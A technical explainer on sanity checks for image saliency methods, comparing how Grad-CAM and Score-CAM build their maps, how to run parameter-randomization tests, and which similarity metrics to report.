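# Sanity checks for saliency methods, and whether Grad-CAM and Score-CAM pass them

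## What saliency maps claim, and why a plausible picture is not evidence

A saliency map is an array of scores, one per pixel or image region, meant to show how much each part of an image mattered to a classifier's output. It is usually displayed as a heatmap over the image. Different methods can produce quite different maps for the same image and classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed an easy way to rule out bad methods: randomize the classifier's weights, or the labels it trains on, and see whether the map changes. A map that stays the same cannot be explaining what the classifier learned. Researchers have applied this check to Grad-CAM, one of the most popular methods, and to Score-CAM, a later alternative that builds its maps from the same ingredients. Anyone choosing between them, or reading that one of them "passes the sanity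 check", needs to know what the check can establish.

### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier is a function. It takes a list of pixel values $x \in \mathbb{R}^d$ and returns one number for each of $C$ classes. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, $d$ is 150,528, since each pixel has three colour values. On ImageNet, the photo collection behind many of the experiments in this field, $C$ is usually 1,000. The predicted class is whichever one gets the highest number. These raw numbers are the logits, $S_c$ for class $c$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

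$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

The probability of "cat" can rise because the cat logit went up or because the other logits went down. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used logits when they searched for images that maximize the score of a single class. With probabilities, the search could succeed just by lowering the other logits.

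Between the pixels and the logits sits a stack of layers, many of them convolutional. A convolutional layer slides small filters across a grid of values. At each position it multiplies the values in a small window by the filter's weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function, typically ReLU, which turns negative results into zero. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, give the general formula; for a filter that moves one step at a time, and leaving out the constant offset that most networks add, it comes to

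$$c_{i,j,o} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{h,w,u} \theta_{h,w,u,o}\, f_{i+h,\,j+w,\,u}\Big)$$

Here $f$ is the layer's input, $u$ runs over the input's channels, $h$ and $w$ run over the window, and $\theta$ holds the weights of filter $o$. Each filter produces one output channel, and that channel's grid of values for a given image is called an activation map. The grids usually get coarser in deeper layers. In the sign-language classifier of *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), the final stage works on a grid of 14 by 14 cells, so each cell corresponds to a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, which is fine enough to locate a hand but too coarse to trace a finger.

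A network's weights start out random. Training adjusts them until the outputs fit the labels of the training images, so the weights hold everything the network has learned from data. But the architecture alone can separate images a little. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) note in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that a single trained linear layer on top of an otherwise random convolutional network can reach about 4% accuracy on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, where guessing would give 0.1%. A saliency map from an untrained network therefore need not look like random noise.

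### What people want a map for

Simonyan and colleagues also introduced the class saliency map. They wanted to rank the pixels of one image by their influence on the logit of one class. If the classifier were linear, $S_c(x) = w^\top x + b$, the size of each weight would settle the matter. A deep network is far from linear, but in the neighbourhood of a given image $x_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient:

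$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

The gradient measures how fast the logit changes as each pixel value changes, and one backward pass through the network computes it for every pixel. One way to score a pixel in a colour image is to take the largest absolute gradient across its three colour channels.

Engineers hope to debug with maps like this. A common example is a classifier that tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Snow is a spurious cue because it goes with the label in the training photos but has nothing to do with the animal. If the test photos have the same pattern, test accuracy won't reveal the problem, but a map that highlights only the snow would. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, describe a similar case, a bicycle photo that a network classified as "person". Their maps highlight the person in the picture, and they trace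 the mistake to a training set in which most bicycle photos also contain people. *VisualBackProp* (2016), which came out of work on self-driving cars, presents visualization as a way to check that a network responds to reasonable cues. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, suggest showing a doctor which part of a scan led to a recommendation, so that the doctor can compensate for the model's weaknesses. However, Mucsányi and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they had yet to see a successful use of explanation methods for debugging.

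All these jobs need the map to be faithful. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, requires an explanation to identify every region that substantially influences the output, and no other regions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes what the model does with an input from what a human would do with it. Viewers tend to accept a map that highlights the dog's face because a person would look there, but nobody has an independent record of what the network used. Mucsányi and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because anyone who had the true explanation to compare against wouldn't need a method to produce one.

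### The other methods, and how researchers judged them

Most of the competing methods started as attempts to fix well-known defects in the plain gradient. Its maps are noisy, with bright pixels scattered across the image. It also gives a feature no credit if the output has stopped changing with that feature, even if the feature contributed to the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output goes from 0 to 1, but the function is flat at 2, so the gradient there is zero and $x$ gets no credit, although it is the only variable.

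Gradient times input multiplies each gradient value by the pixel value itself, which for a linear model is exactly that pixel's contribution to the score. Integrated Gradients, the proposal of Sundararajan and colleagues, deals with the flat spot by averaging gradients along a straight path from a baseline image $x'$, typically all black, to the real image:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

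The scores then add up to the difference between the network's output on the image and its output on the baseline, a property called completeness. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the output score backwards one layer at a time, keeping the total constant, until it is divided among the pixels. For ReLU networks without bias terms, one common version of LRP is equivalent to gradient times input.

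SmoothGrad aims to reduce noise in the saliency map. It adds random noise to the image, computes a map for each noisy copy and averages the maps. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. Guided Backpropagation, from Springenberg and colleagues, changes the backward pass by discarding negative gradients at every ReLU, along with gradients at positions where the ReLU was off. This produces crisp outlines of objects. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that crisp map, pixel by pixel, with Grad-CAM's coarse one. *Grad-CAM* (2016) presents the product as both high-resolution and focused on the chosen class.

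Researchers judged these to be improvements largely by looking at the maps. With no ground truth available, Smilkov and colleagues followed earlier work and judged "visual coherence", meaning that the highlights fall on the object and not the background. They inspected a random sample of 200 images this way. They also compared maps for two objects in the same picture to see whether the highlights moved with the class, which is a better test because it at least involves the classifier's output. Judging by coherence would penalize a correct map of the husky-and-wolf classifier, because that map would highlight the snow.

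Sundararajan and colleagues ran into the same problem. No empirical evaluation they could think of could tell apart faults in the model, faults in the method and artifacts of altering the image. They relied instead on axioms such as completeness, which a method can be proved to satisfy.

### The edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp transitions in an image without using training data or a classifier. Adebayo and colleagues placed its output for three photographs beside the saliency maps that common methods produced for Inception v3, a standard ImageNet network. Several of the maps looked very similar to the edge detector's output, especially those from Guided Backpropagation and its variants. The edges also tended to fall on features that a person would call relevant to the class, so someone who saw only the edge picture, labeled with the correct class, could easily mistake it for an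 explanation.

In another comparison, they blanked out everything in a photograph except its edges and recomputed the maps. The Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps looked much the same as those for the full image.

They work out the mechanism behind this for a toy network with one 3-by-3 filter, a ReLU, and a sum over all positions. In this network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nearby ReLUs are on. That pattern is the same throughout a patch of uniform colour, so the gradient is constant there. The pattern changes at an edge, so the edge shows up in the map. The filter doesn't have to be trained for this to happen. They say only that "perhaps" the same thing happens in deep stacks of layers.

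Multiplying the saliency map by the image causes a related problem. Smilkov and colleagues had pointed out a year earlier that a black-white edge in the photo can create an edge in the final picture even where the map has none. If black is stored as zero, the multiplication also prevents a black ball on a white background from ever being highlighted, however much the classifier depends on it.

The edge comparison alone does not show that a saliency method fails. It rests on a few images, and the resemblance is judged by eye, which is the kind of judgement in question. A classifier might really depend on outlines, in which case a faithful map would look like an edge map. Changing the classifier while keeping the image fixed settles the question. Adebayo and colleagues did this with a network trained to estimate bone age from X-rays of children's hands. The Guided Backpropagation map from the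 trained network was virtually indistinguishable from the one produced by the same architecture with completely random weights, so a radiologist who found the first map convincing would have found the second just as convincing.

### What a check can rule out

Every explanation method has invariances, which are changes to the model or the data that don't affect its output. The edge detector is invariant to any change in the classifier. Adebayo and colleagues argue that one can safely reject a method for a task if it has an invariance that conflicts with that task. They give the example of a model trained on CT scans whose diagnoses have been randomly shuffled. If the explanations are the same as for a model trained on the correct diagnoses, they don't explain anything about how scans relate to diagnoses.

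This argument is limited to debugging. Debugging depends on what the weights encode, so a map that ignores the weights is useless for it. The same map might still be informative about the architecture, and the 4% result suggests that the architecture contributes something before any training. Some insensitivity to the weights is even desirable. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with identical outputs on every input get identical maps, however different their weights. The randomization tests don't conflict with this requirement, because re-initializing the weights of a trained network almost always changes what it computes.

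Sensitivity to the model is necessary for a map to explain the model, and Mucsányi and colleagues call it the bare minimum, but it is far from sufficient. A method could seed a random number generator with the network's weights and paint the resulting noise over the image. Any change to the weights would completely change the picture, so the method would pass a sensitivity test while explaining nothing.

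Real methods can also pass the same sanity check and still differ in faithfulness. Wang and colleagues report that Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++ both pass the parameter randomization test. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* compared the two on the sign-language classifier, using 200 test images, and found the Grad-CAM++ maps sharper and tightly bounded to the fingers, but less faithful. When only the region that Grad-CAM++ marked was left visible, the network's confidence fell by 97.40% on average. Some of that drop is expected, because a compact map leaves less of the image visible and a heavily masked photo is unlike anything in the training set. Even so, the sharper maps were the worse guide to a network that drew on the whole hand, and the randomization test would not have revealed this.

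Adebayo and colleagues list Grad-CAM among the methods that pass the sanity checks, and Wang and colleagues say Score-CAM passes too. Because a pass is a yes-or-no result, it can't show which of the two methods is better. What does a pass justify believing about a Grad-CAM or Score-CAM map, given how each method builds it?

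## How Grad-CAM and Score-CAM compute a map

Grad-CAM and Score-CAM build their maps from the same activation maps and differ only in how much weight they give each one. Both work on a target layer, usually the last convolutional layer of the network. If $A^k$ is the activation map of channel $k$ in that layer, and $\alpha_k^c$ is the weight of that channel for class $c$, both methods compute

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

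and stretch the result to the size of the image. The activation maps are the same whichever class one asks about, so any difference between the "cat" map and the "dog" map of a single photo has to come from the weights.

### The original CAM

The formula goes back to class activation mapping (CAM), which works only for networks that end in a particular way. After the last convolutional layer, such a network averages each activation map down to one number, a step called global average pooling. A single linear layer then turns these averages into logits. With $Z$ cells in the grid, and leaving out constant offsets, the logit for class $c$ is

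$$S^c = \sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\ \sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k$$

The two expressions differ only in the order of the sums. The left one is the calculation that the network performs. The right one writes the same logit as an average over cells of $\sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k$, which is the CAM map. The weights come directly from the linear layer. In the ResNet-50 that Mucsányi and colleagues use as their example, the last layer produces 2,048 activation maps of 7 by 7 cells, and the linear layer has 1,000 rows of 2,048 weights, so a map for one class uses one row.

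A small example will be useful for comparing the methods. Take a grid of four cells and a target layer with three channels:

$$A^1=(4,1,0,0),\quad A^2=(0,1,4,0),\quad A^3=(1,0,1,2)$$

The network averages each channel, which gives 1.25, 1.25 and 1, and applies the weights $(2, -1, 0.5)$ to get the class logit, $2.5 - 1.25 + 0.5 = 1.75$. The CAM map is $(8.5, 1, -3.5, 1)$, and its average is also 1.75. Cell 1 raises the logit, and cell 3, where channel 2 is strongly active, lowers it.

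In this kind of network, CAM divides the logit exactly among the cells of the target layer. But the map doesn't establish which pixels made those cells active, because a cell's value usually depends on a much larger window of the photo than the patch the cell covers on the heatmap.

Many networks don't end this way. VGG-16, an older ImageNet classifier that appears in much of this literature, has several fully connected layers between the last convolution and the logits, so it has no single row of weights to read off. Using CAM on it means replacing those layers and retraining. *Grad-CAM* reports that this raises classification error from 30.38% to 33.40%. The map then explains the modified network rather than the original.

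### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM replaces the missing weights with gradients. It runs the image through the network and takes the logit of the chosen class. It then runs backwards from that logit to the target layer, which gives a gradient for every cell of every activation map. The weight of a channel is the average of its gradients:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

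A weight of 0.5 means that slightly raising the activation in one cell of this channel raises the logit by half that amount, on average over the cells. *Grad-CAM* describes the weight as a partial linearization of the network after the target layer. The class logit can be replaced by any differentiable output, such as the score for a word in a generated caption.

In the toy example, every cell of channel $k$ has the gradient $w_k/4$, because the network averages over four cells and multiplies by $w_k$. The Grad-CAM weights are therefore $(0.5, -0.25, 0.125)$, and the weighted sum is $(2.125, 0.25, -0.875, 0.25)$. This is the CAM map divided by four, and rescaling the heatmap for display removes that difference. For any network that ends with this averaging and a linear layer, Grad-CAM produces the CAM map, up to a constant factor, and then applies a ReLU.

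The ReLU sets cell 3 to zero, which gives $(2.125, 0.25, 0, 0.25)$. *Grad-CAM* justifies this step by arguing that users want the features that count in favour of the class, and that negative cells probably belong to other objects in the picture. Without the ReLU, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the desired class and located objects less well. With it, however, a cell that lowers the logit looks the same as a cell that has no effect on it.

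The last step is bilinear upsampling, which fills in the pixels between cell centres by blending the nearest values. On VGG-16 the map starts as a 14 by 14 grid. The heatmap's smooth contours come from this blending and contain no extra information about the network. An earlier target layer would provide a finer grid, but its maps would be less class-specific, so the last convolutional layer is the usual choice.

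A channel with a negative weight can still make the class more probable. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so, as *Beyond Softmax* (2025) points out, adding the same constant to a feature's weight for every class doesn't change any probability. Suppose the toy network has a rival class whose weight for channel 2 is −3. Activity in channel 2 lowers both logits, but it lowers the rival's more, so it makes our class more probable. Now add 2 to both weights, making ours 1 and the rival's −1. The probabilities for every image stay the same, but the Grad-CAM weight of channel 2 goes from −0.25 to 0.25, and cell 3 goes from 0 to 1.125. A dark region in a Grad-CAM map means that the region doesn't raise this logit, but it may still be a reason why the class won.

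Later variants of Grad-CAM combine the gradients with the activations differently. Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a weighted average of a channel's positive gradients, using higher-order derivatives to weight each cell. HiResCAM skips the averaging and multiplies each activation by the gradient at its own cell before summing over channels. If the network ends in average pooling and one linear layer, the gradient is the same at every cell in a channel, so HiResCAM and Grad-CAM give the same sum.

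### The case against gradients

Wang and colleagues make two arguments for replacing the gradient when they introduce Score-CAM.

Wang and colleagues designed Score-CAM to avoid gradients, partly because gradients can saturate, or shrink towards zero where the network's output is flat. Integrated Gradients was designed to solve the same problem. They also argue that gradients can be noisy, but their evidence is a map of the plain gradient at the pixels, which has to pass back through the whole network. Grad-CAM's gradients only go back to the target layer. On a ResNet-50 these gradients can't saturate, because only an average and a linear layer lie between the target layer and the output, so the gradient is constant. On VGG-16, which Wang and colleagues used for most of their experiments, the fully connected layers contain ReLUs, so the saturation argument has some merit there.

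It also matters which output one differentiates. Grad-CAM was defined with the logit, but Wang and colleagues restate it with the class probability, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, let the same symbol stand for either. The gradient of the probability is

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k} = P_c\Big(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k} - \sum_m P_m \frac{\partial S_m}{\partial A_{ij}^k}\Big)$$

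As $P_c$ approaches 1, the sum inside the brackets approaches $\partial S_c/\partial A_{ij}^k$ and the whole expression goes to zero. A version of Grad-CAM that differentiates probabilities therefore gets tiny gradients on the images where the classifier is most confident. The original version avoids this by differentiating the pre-softmax score $S_c$.

They also argue that Grad-CAM's weights can show "false confidence". If one channel has a higher Grad-CAM weight than another, they reason, the region it marks should matter at least as much to the class. They tested this by upsampling single activation maps, masking the photo with each one, and recording how much the class score rose above that of an empty input. In their example, three channels had weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021. The channel with the highest weight marked the head, but keeping only the head raised the score the least.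 They suggest that averaging the gradients, or vanishing gradients, may be the cause.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a channel with a high weight can still contribute little to the logit. In the toy network, a channel's contribution is its weight times its average activation. If channel 1's activations shrink tenfold, to $(0.4, 0.1, 0, 0)$, its Grad-CAM weight is still the highest at 0.5, but its contribution falls from 2.5 to 0.25, below channel 3's 0.5. A ranking of the weights alone misses this change, while Grad-CAM's map reflects it because the map multiplies each weight by the channel's activations.

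The masking test also assumes a particular definition of importance, because it measures a region's effect when nearly everything else is removed. An equally reasonable measure is how far the score falls when only that region is removed. A head might matter a great deal by this measure if the network needs the head and the body together. *Poly-CAM* (2022) proposes several alternative weights, including one based on this drop and another that adds the rise and the drop. False confidence therefore shows that gradients and masks give different measures of a channel's importance, but determining which is wrong requires further evidence.

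### Score-CAM

Score-CAM uses the masking test itself to set the weights. For an image $X$ and a class $c$, it goes through these steps:

1. Run the image through the network and store the activation maps of the target layer.
2. Upsample each activation map to the size of the image.
3. Rescale each upsampled map so that its smallest value is 0 and its largest is 1. Call the result $H^k$.
4. Multiply the image by $H^k$, pixel by pixel. Regions where the channel is active stay visible and the rest fades out.
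5. Run each masked image through the network and record its score for class $c$.
6. Turn the scores into weights, and use them to add up the original activation maps.

Wang and colleagues define the weight in terms of a baseline image $X_b$, which contains no information:

$$\alpha_k^c = f^c(X \circ H^k) - f^c(X_b)$$

where $\circ$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. They set the baseline to zero. They also normalized their images by subtracting the average ImageNet colour, so if the zero applies after that step, as the order of their description suggests, the masked regions fade to a dull grey and not to black.

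The rescaling in step 3 discards the channel's strength. In the toy example, $A^1$ becomes $(1, 0.25, 0, 0)$, and a version of $A^1$ ten times weaker would give the same mask and the same weight. Strength still affects the final map because the sum in step 6 uses the original activation maps. A channel with the same value everywhere can't be rescaled, because rescaling divides by the difference between its largest and smallest values, which is zero. InterpretDL, an explanation library for the PaddlePaddle framework, leaves such channels as they are.

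### Which softmax?

Step 5 leaves open what "score" means, and step 6 how the scores become weights. Wang and colleagues' paper isn't consistent on this. In the text, they argue that raw logits vary unpredictably from one forward pass to the next, and say that they use the "post-softmax value" as the weight. The natural reading is that the weight is the probability of the class on the masked image. Their Algorithm 1 does something else. It takes the logit for each masked image, subtracts the baseline's logit and applies a softmax across the channels, so that the weights add up to one:

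$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{\exp\big(S^c(X\circ H^k) - S^c(X_b)\big)}{\sum_m \exp\big(S^c(X\circ H^m) - S^c(X_b)\big)}$$

The cat probability of a masked image depends on how its cat score compares with the scores of the 999 other classes on that image. Algorithm 1 instead compares it with the cat scores of the other masked images, so the other classes have no effect. The baseline has no effect either, because subtracting the same number from every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, which cancels.

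Wang and colleagues show that some kind of softmax matters. In a photo of a dog and a cat, the map weighted by raw logits for "cat" highlighted both animals, while the softmax version separated them. This result doesn't show which softmax they meant, since either one can widen the gaps between channels.

Other researchers have interpreted Score-CAM's weights in different ways. *Poly-CAM* and *Reliable Visualization for Deep Speaker Recognition* (2022), which applies CAM methods to audio, both describe weights based on class probabilities. *Visualizing convolutional neural network for classifying gravitational waves from core-collapse supernovae* (2023) follows the definition literally. It uses the difference between the masked image's score and a black image's score, with no softmax across channels, so the weights can be negative.

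The software is split as well. In the README of their code repository, Wang and colleagues list several reimplementations, and these do not all compute the same thing:

- TorchCAM, a library for PyTorch, follows Algorithm 1. Fernandez, in *Source code for torchcam.methods.activation*, takes the softmax across channels of differences in logits. The code subtracts the logit of the unmasked photo where the paper has the baseline, which makes no difference because the term cancels.
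- InterpretDL uses the class probability of each masked image as the weight, with no baseline and no softmax across channels.
- The MATLAB version, *Explainable AI interpreting the classification using score CAM*, applies a softmax across channels to the scores from MATLAB's `classify` function, which for a standard classifier are already probabilities.

The double softmax in the MATLAB version makes the channel weights much more similar. Probabilities differ by at most 1, so after the second softmax the largest weight is at most $e \approx 2.7$ times the smallest. With hundreds of channels, the result is close to a plain average of the activation maps for any class. Under Algorithm 1, a gap of 5 between two logits makes one weight about 148 times the other, so a few channels can dominate the map.

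The user amirro1 (2024) reported an extreme case in tf-keras-vis, the TensorFlow version on the same list. According to the report, *scorecam seems to be weighting all feature maps equally*, the masked images got different scores, but a softmax in the code pushed every weight to 1. This can happen with a yes-or-no classifier that has a single output, because the softmax of a single number is always 1. The map would then be the sum of the activation maps, regardless of the masked images.

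A result reported for "Score-CAM" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the implementation. Using class probabilities has the clear advantage that the weight change in the rival-class example doesn't affect the Score-CAM maps, because it leaves every probability the same, even on masked images. The same weight change can alter the maps from Algorithm 1, and it does alter Grad-CAM's.

### Weights that are never negative

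The weights are all positive, whether they are class probabilities or come from a softmax across channels. The toy example has no layers before the target layer, and therefore no image to mask, so the scores must be assumed. If the three masked images get logits of 3, 1 and 2, Algorithm 1 gives weights of about 0.665, 0.090 and 0.245.

| Method | Weights of channels 1, 2, 3 | Map over cells 1 to 4 |
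|---|---|---|
| CAM, no ReLU | 2, −1, 0.5 | 8.5, 1, −3.5, 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.5, −0.25, 0.125 | 2.125, 0.25, 0, 0.25 |
| Score-CAM | 0.665, 0.090, 0.245 | 2.91, 0.76, 0.60, 0.49 |

Both methods score cell 1 far above the others. They disagree about cell 3, which has the lowest score in the Grad-CAM map but scores higher than cell 4 in the Score-CAM map. The difference comes from channel 2, which lowers the class logit. Grad-CAM subtracts this channel. Score-CAM weights can be close to zero but never negative, so channel 2 still adds to the map despite its small weight, supplying 0.36 of the 0.60 in cell 3.

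When the target layer ends in a ReLU, as it does in most of these networks, the activations can't be negative either. Every term in Score-CAM's sum is then zero or more, so the ReLU in its formula has no effect. In InterpretDL, the corresponding line is commented out. Under Algorithm 1 the weights also add to one, so the map is a weighted average of the activation maps, and any cell where some channel is active gets a positive score. In Grad-CAM, channels whose weights have opposite signs can cancel, so a cell where many channels are active can still score zero.

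### What each map costs

Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and a backward pass that stops at the target layer. Score-CAM needs one forward pass to get the activation maps and then another for each channel's masked image, or 2,049 passes for one map on a ResNet-50. The masked images don't depend on each other, so they can go through the network in batches. TorchCAM's default batch size of 32 gives 64 batches, though the amount of arithmetic stays the same. Score-CAM never needs a gradient, so it also works with software that can run a network and read its activations but can't differentiate it.

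*Relevance CAM* proposes a CAM method with weights based on layer-wise relevance propagation. It reports an average of 16.67 seconds for a Score-CAM map and 0.031 seconds for one of its own, a ratio of more than 500. This is a rough guide to the gap between Score-CAM and Grad-CAM, because Grad-CAM also works backwards from the output and doesn't run the network once per channel. At 16.67 seconds each, Score-CAM maps for 2,000 images would take over nine hours. A randomization test multiplies that time, because it needs a new map for each image every time it randomizes another part of the network.

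## How to run the randomization tests

The parameter randomization test needs a trained classifier, a set of images and code that computes saliency maps, but no further training. The label randomization test requires training a second network on shuffled labels to compare with the classifier. A check that requires less computation uses the same network and changes only the class that the map explains.

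### The parameter randomization test

The procedure is short:

1. Choose the images, and fix the class to explain for each one.
2. Compute the saliency maps for the trained network.
3. Copy the network and re-initialize some or all of its weights at random.
4. Compute the maps again, with the same images, classes and settings.
5. Calculate a similarity score for each pair of maps, and average over the images.
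6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with other random seeds.

The class being explained has to stay fixed because new weights change the network's predictions. A script that always explains the top prediction might compare a "junco" map from the trained network with a "teapot" map from the random one, and the maps could differ for that reason alone. The target layer, the choice between logits and probabilities, and any baseline image must stay fixed too.

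Step 3 leaves the most room for choice. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists the common options: re-initializing the whole network, single layers, or layers cumulatively from either end.

Re-initializing all the layers at once takes the least compute and is the most basic test of whether the learned weights affect the map at all. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) did this for SEAMS, a saliency method whose maps can resemble the output of an edge detector. Over 100 ImageNet photos, the average correlation between the trained network's map and the random network's map was 0.278. The regions scoring above 0.5 in the two maps shared only 4.2% of their combined area. An edge detector would have scored a perfect match on both measures, so SEAMS isn't just detecting edges. But a single comparison can't show which layers the map depends on, so a method that used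 the early layers and ignored the last one could pass.

Cascading randomization can catch such a method. In the top-down version, one re-initializes the output layer and computes the maps, then re-initializes the next layer as well, and so on down to the input. This gives a curve of similarity to the original maps against depth. The first steps are the most demanding because randomizing the output layer makes the network's predictions worthless, so a map that hasn't changed can't be explaining them.

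The curve takes longer to produce. With five seeds and a 17-stage network, each image needs 86 maps, compared with six for full randomization. *Relevance CAM* reports that Score-CAM takes 16.67 seconds per map. At that speed, 100 images would take about 40 hours instead of under three. Each step also keeps the earlier layers random, so a change at the fifth step might come from the fifth layer or from its combination with the four random layers above it.

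Re-initializing one layer while keeping the others trained isolates the map's dependence on that layer. The bottom-up cascade is less informative about which layers the map depends on, because random weights near the input scramble the input to every later layer.

Some researchers randomize only part of the network. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) re-initialized only the last three layers of VGG-16 and left its 13 convolutional layers unchanged. This reasonably tests whether a map depends on the top of the network, but it can't show whether the map depends on the layers below.

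### Making the network properly random

Many networks, including Inception v3 and ResNet-50, use batch normalization, which standardizes each channel with a stored mean and variance, then applies a learned scale and shift. All four numbers come from training. Adebayo and colleagues re-initialized the batch-norm variables along with the filter weights and biases. In PyTorch, the stored mean and variance aren't in a network's list of parameters, so a script that loops over that list will leave them in place, and the randomized network will keep a little of what it learned.

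The distribution of the new weights also matters. For their small convolutional network, Adebayo and colleagues drew weights from a truncated normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01, and they got the same results with a uniform distribution. In a deep network without batch normalization, however, such small weights shrink the signal at every layer. A 3-by-3 filter over 64 channels adds up 576 products, so its output is typically about $0.01 \times \sqrt{576} = 0.24$ times as large as its input. After ten such layers, less than a millionth of the signal is left. *What Pixels Are Enough?* instead gave each kind of parameter its own distribution, including Kaiming initialization, which sets the spread of the weights so that signals stay roughly the same size from layer to layer.

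If the signal dies out, the map may be constant. *Playing the network backward* (2026) found this with LIME and KernelSHAP, which hide patches of the image and fit a simple model to the network's responses. On a fully randomized ResNet-50, the output no longer depended on the patches, so every patch got the same score. A rank correlation with a constant map is undefined, and the paper counts it as 0. This treats a constant map as a complete change, which favors the method, so it is worth reporting how often this happens.

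A single random network can also give an unrepresentative result. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which tests explanations of weather-forecasting networks, uses five random seeds. It displays the random network's map that is most similar to the trained network's, which is the choice least favorable to the explanation method. It also compares the trained and random networks' maps with the input, which is helpful since two maps can resemble each other simply because both resemble the input.

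### Measuring how similar two maps are

Adebayo and colleagues used four similarity scores. Two of them are versions of Spearman rank correlation, which asks whether two maps put the pixels in the same order. Replace each pixel's score with its rank, from 1 for the lowest to $n$ for the highest. If pixel $i$ has rank $r_i$ in the first map and $s_i$ in the second, then

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2 \sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}}$$

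where the bars denote averages. When no two pixels in a map tie, this simplifies to

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i (r_i-s_i)^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The score is 1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse order and about 0 for unrelated orders. One version ranks the scores as they are. The other ranks their absolute values, so that strong evidence against a class counts the same as strong evidence for it. A small example shows how far apart the two can be:

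| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network's map | 8 | −5 | 3 | −1 |
| Random network's map | 7 | 6 | −2 | −1 |
| Signed ranks, trained | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Signed ranks, random | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Absolute ranks, trained | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Absolute ranks, random | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The signed ranks differ by 0, −2, 2 and 0. The squares add up to 8, so $\rho = 1 - 48/60 = 0.2$. The absolute ranks are identical, so $\rho = 1$. The signed correlation averages exactly 0 over the 16 ways to assign signs to the second map, while the absolute correlation is always 1. If randomizing a network scrambles only the signs of a map, the absolute correlation will not detect the change.

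The choice makes no difference for Grad-CAM and Score-CAM, because their final maps contain no negative scores. Ties are the bigger concern, since Grad-CAM's ReLU can set many cells to zero. Tied cells share the average of their ranks, and only the first formula is exact when there are ties.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two maps in small windows, then averages over the windows. Within each window it compares average brightness, contrast and pattern. In its usual form, for windows $x$ and $y$,

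$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}$$

where $\mu$ is the average in a window, $\sigma^2$ the variance and $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. They are usually $(0.01L)^2$ and $(0.03L)^2$, where $L$ is the range of possible values; 0.01 and 0.03 are the defaults in Lightning AI's *Structural Similarity Index Measure (SSIM)*. Adebayo and colleagues used windows 5 pixels wide, while Lightning AI's default is 11. Unlike Spearman correlation, SSIM depends on how one scales the maps, so a reported value means little without the scaling and the window size.

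The fourth score uses histograms of oriented gradients (HOG). These "gradients" are slopes in the saliency map itself and have nothing to do with the network. The map $M$ is cut into square cells, 16 pixels wide in the 2018 study. Within each cell $C$, one groups the pixels by the direction $\theta$ of the slope and adds up its steepness:

$$h_{C,b} = \sum_{p \in C,\ \theta(p) \in b} \lVert \nabla M(p) \rVert$$

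Here $b$ is a range of directions. Stringing together the histograms of all cells (software usually also normalizes them between neighbouring cells) gives one long list $h$ for the first map and another, $g$, for the second. The score is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the two lists:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j (h_j-\bar h)(g_j-\bar g)}{\sqrt{\sum_j (h_j-\bar h)^2 \sum_j (g_j-\bar g)^2}}$$

HOG correlation can be high when two saliency maps share outlines, even if the scores inside those outlines differ. *Playing the network backward* found a HOG correlation of about 0.86 but a low Spearman correlation for LIME and KernelSHAP on VGG-16. Both methods score whole patches whose boundaries come from the image, so changing the weights doesn't move the boundaries. Reporting both correlations shows when the maps share outlines but not scores.

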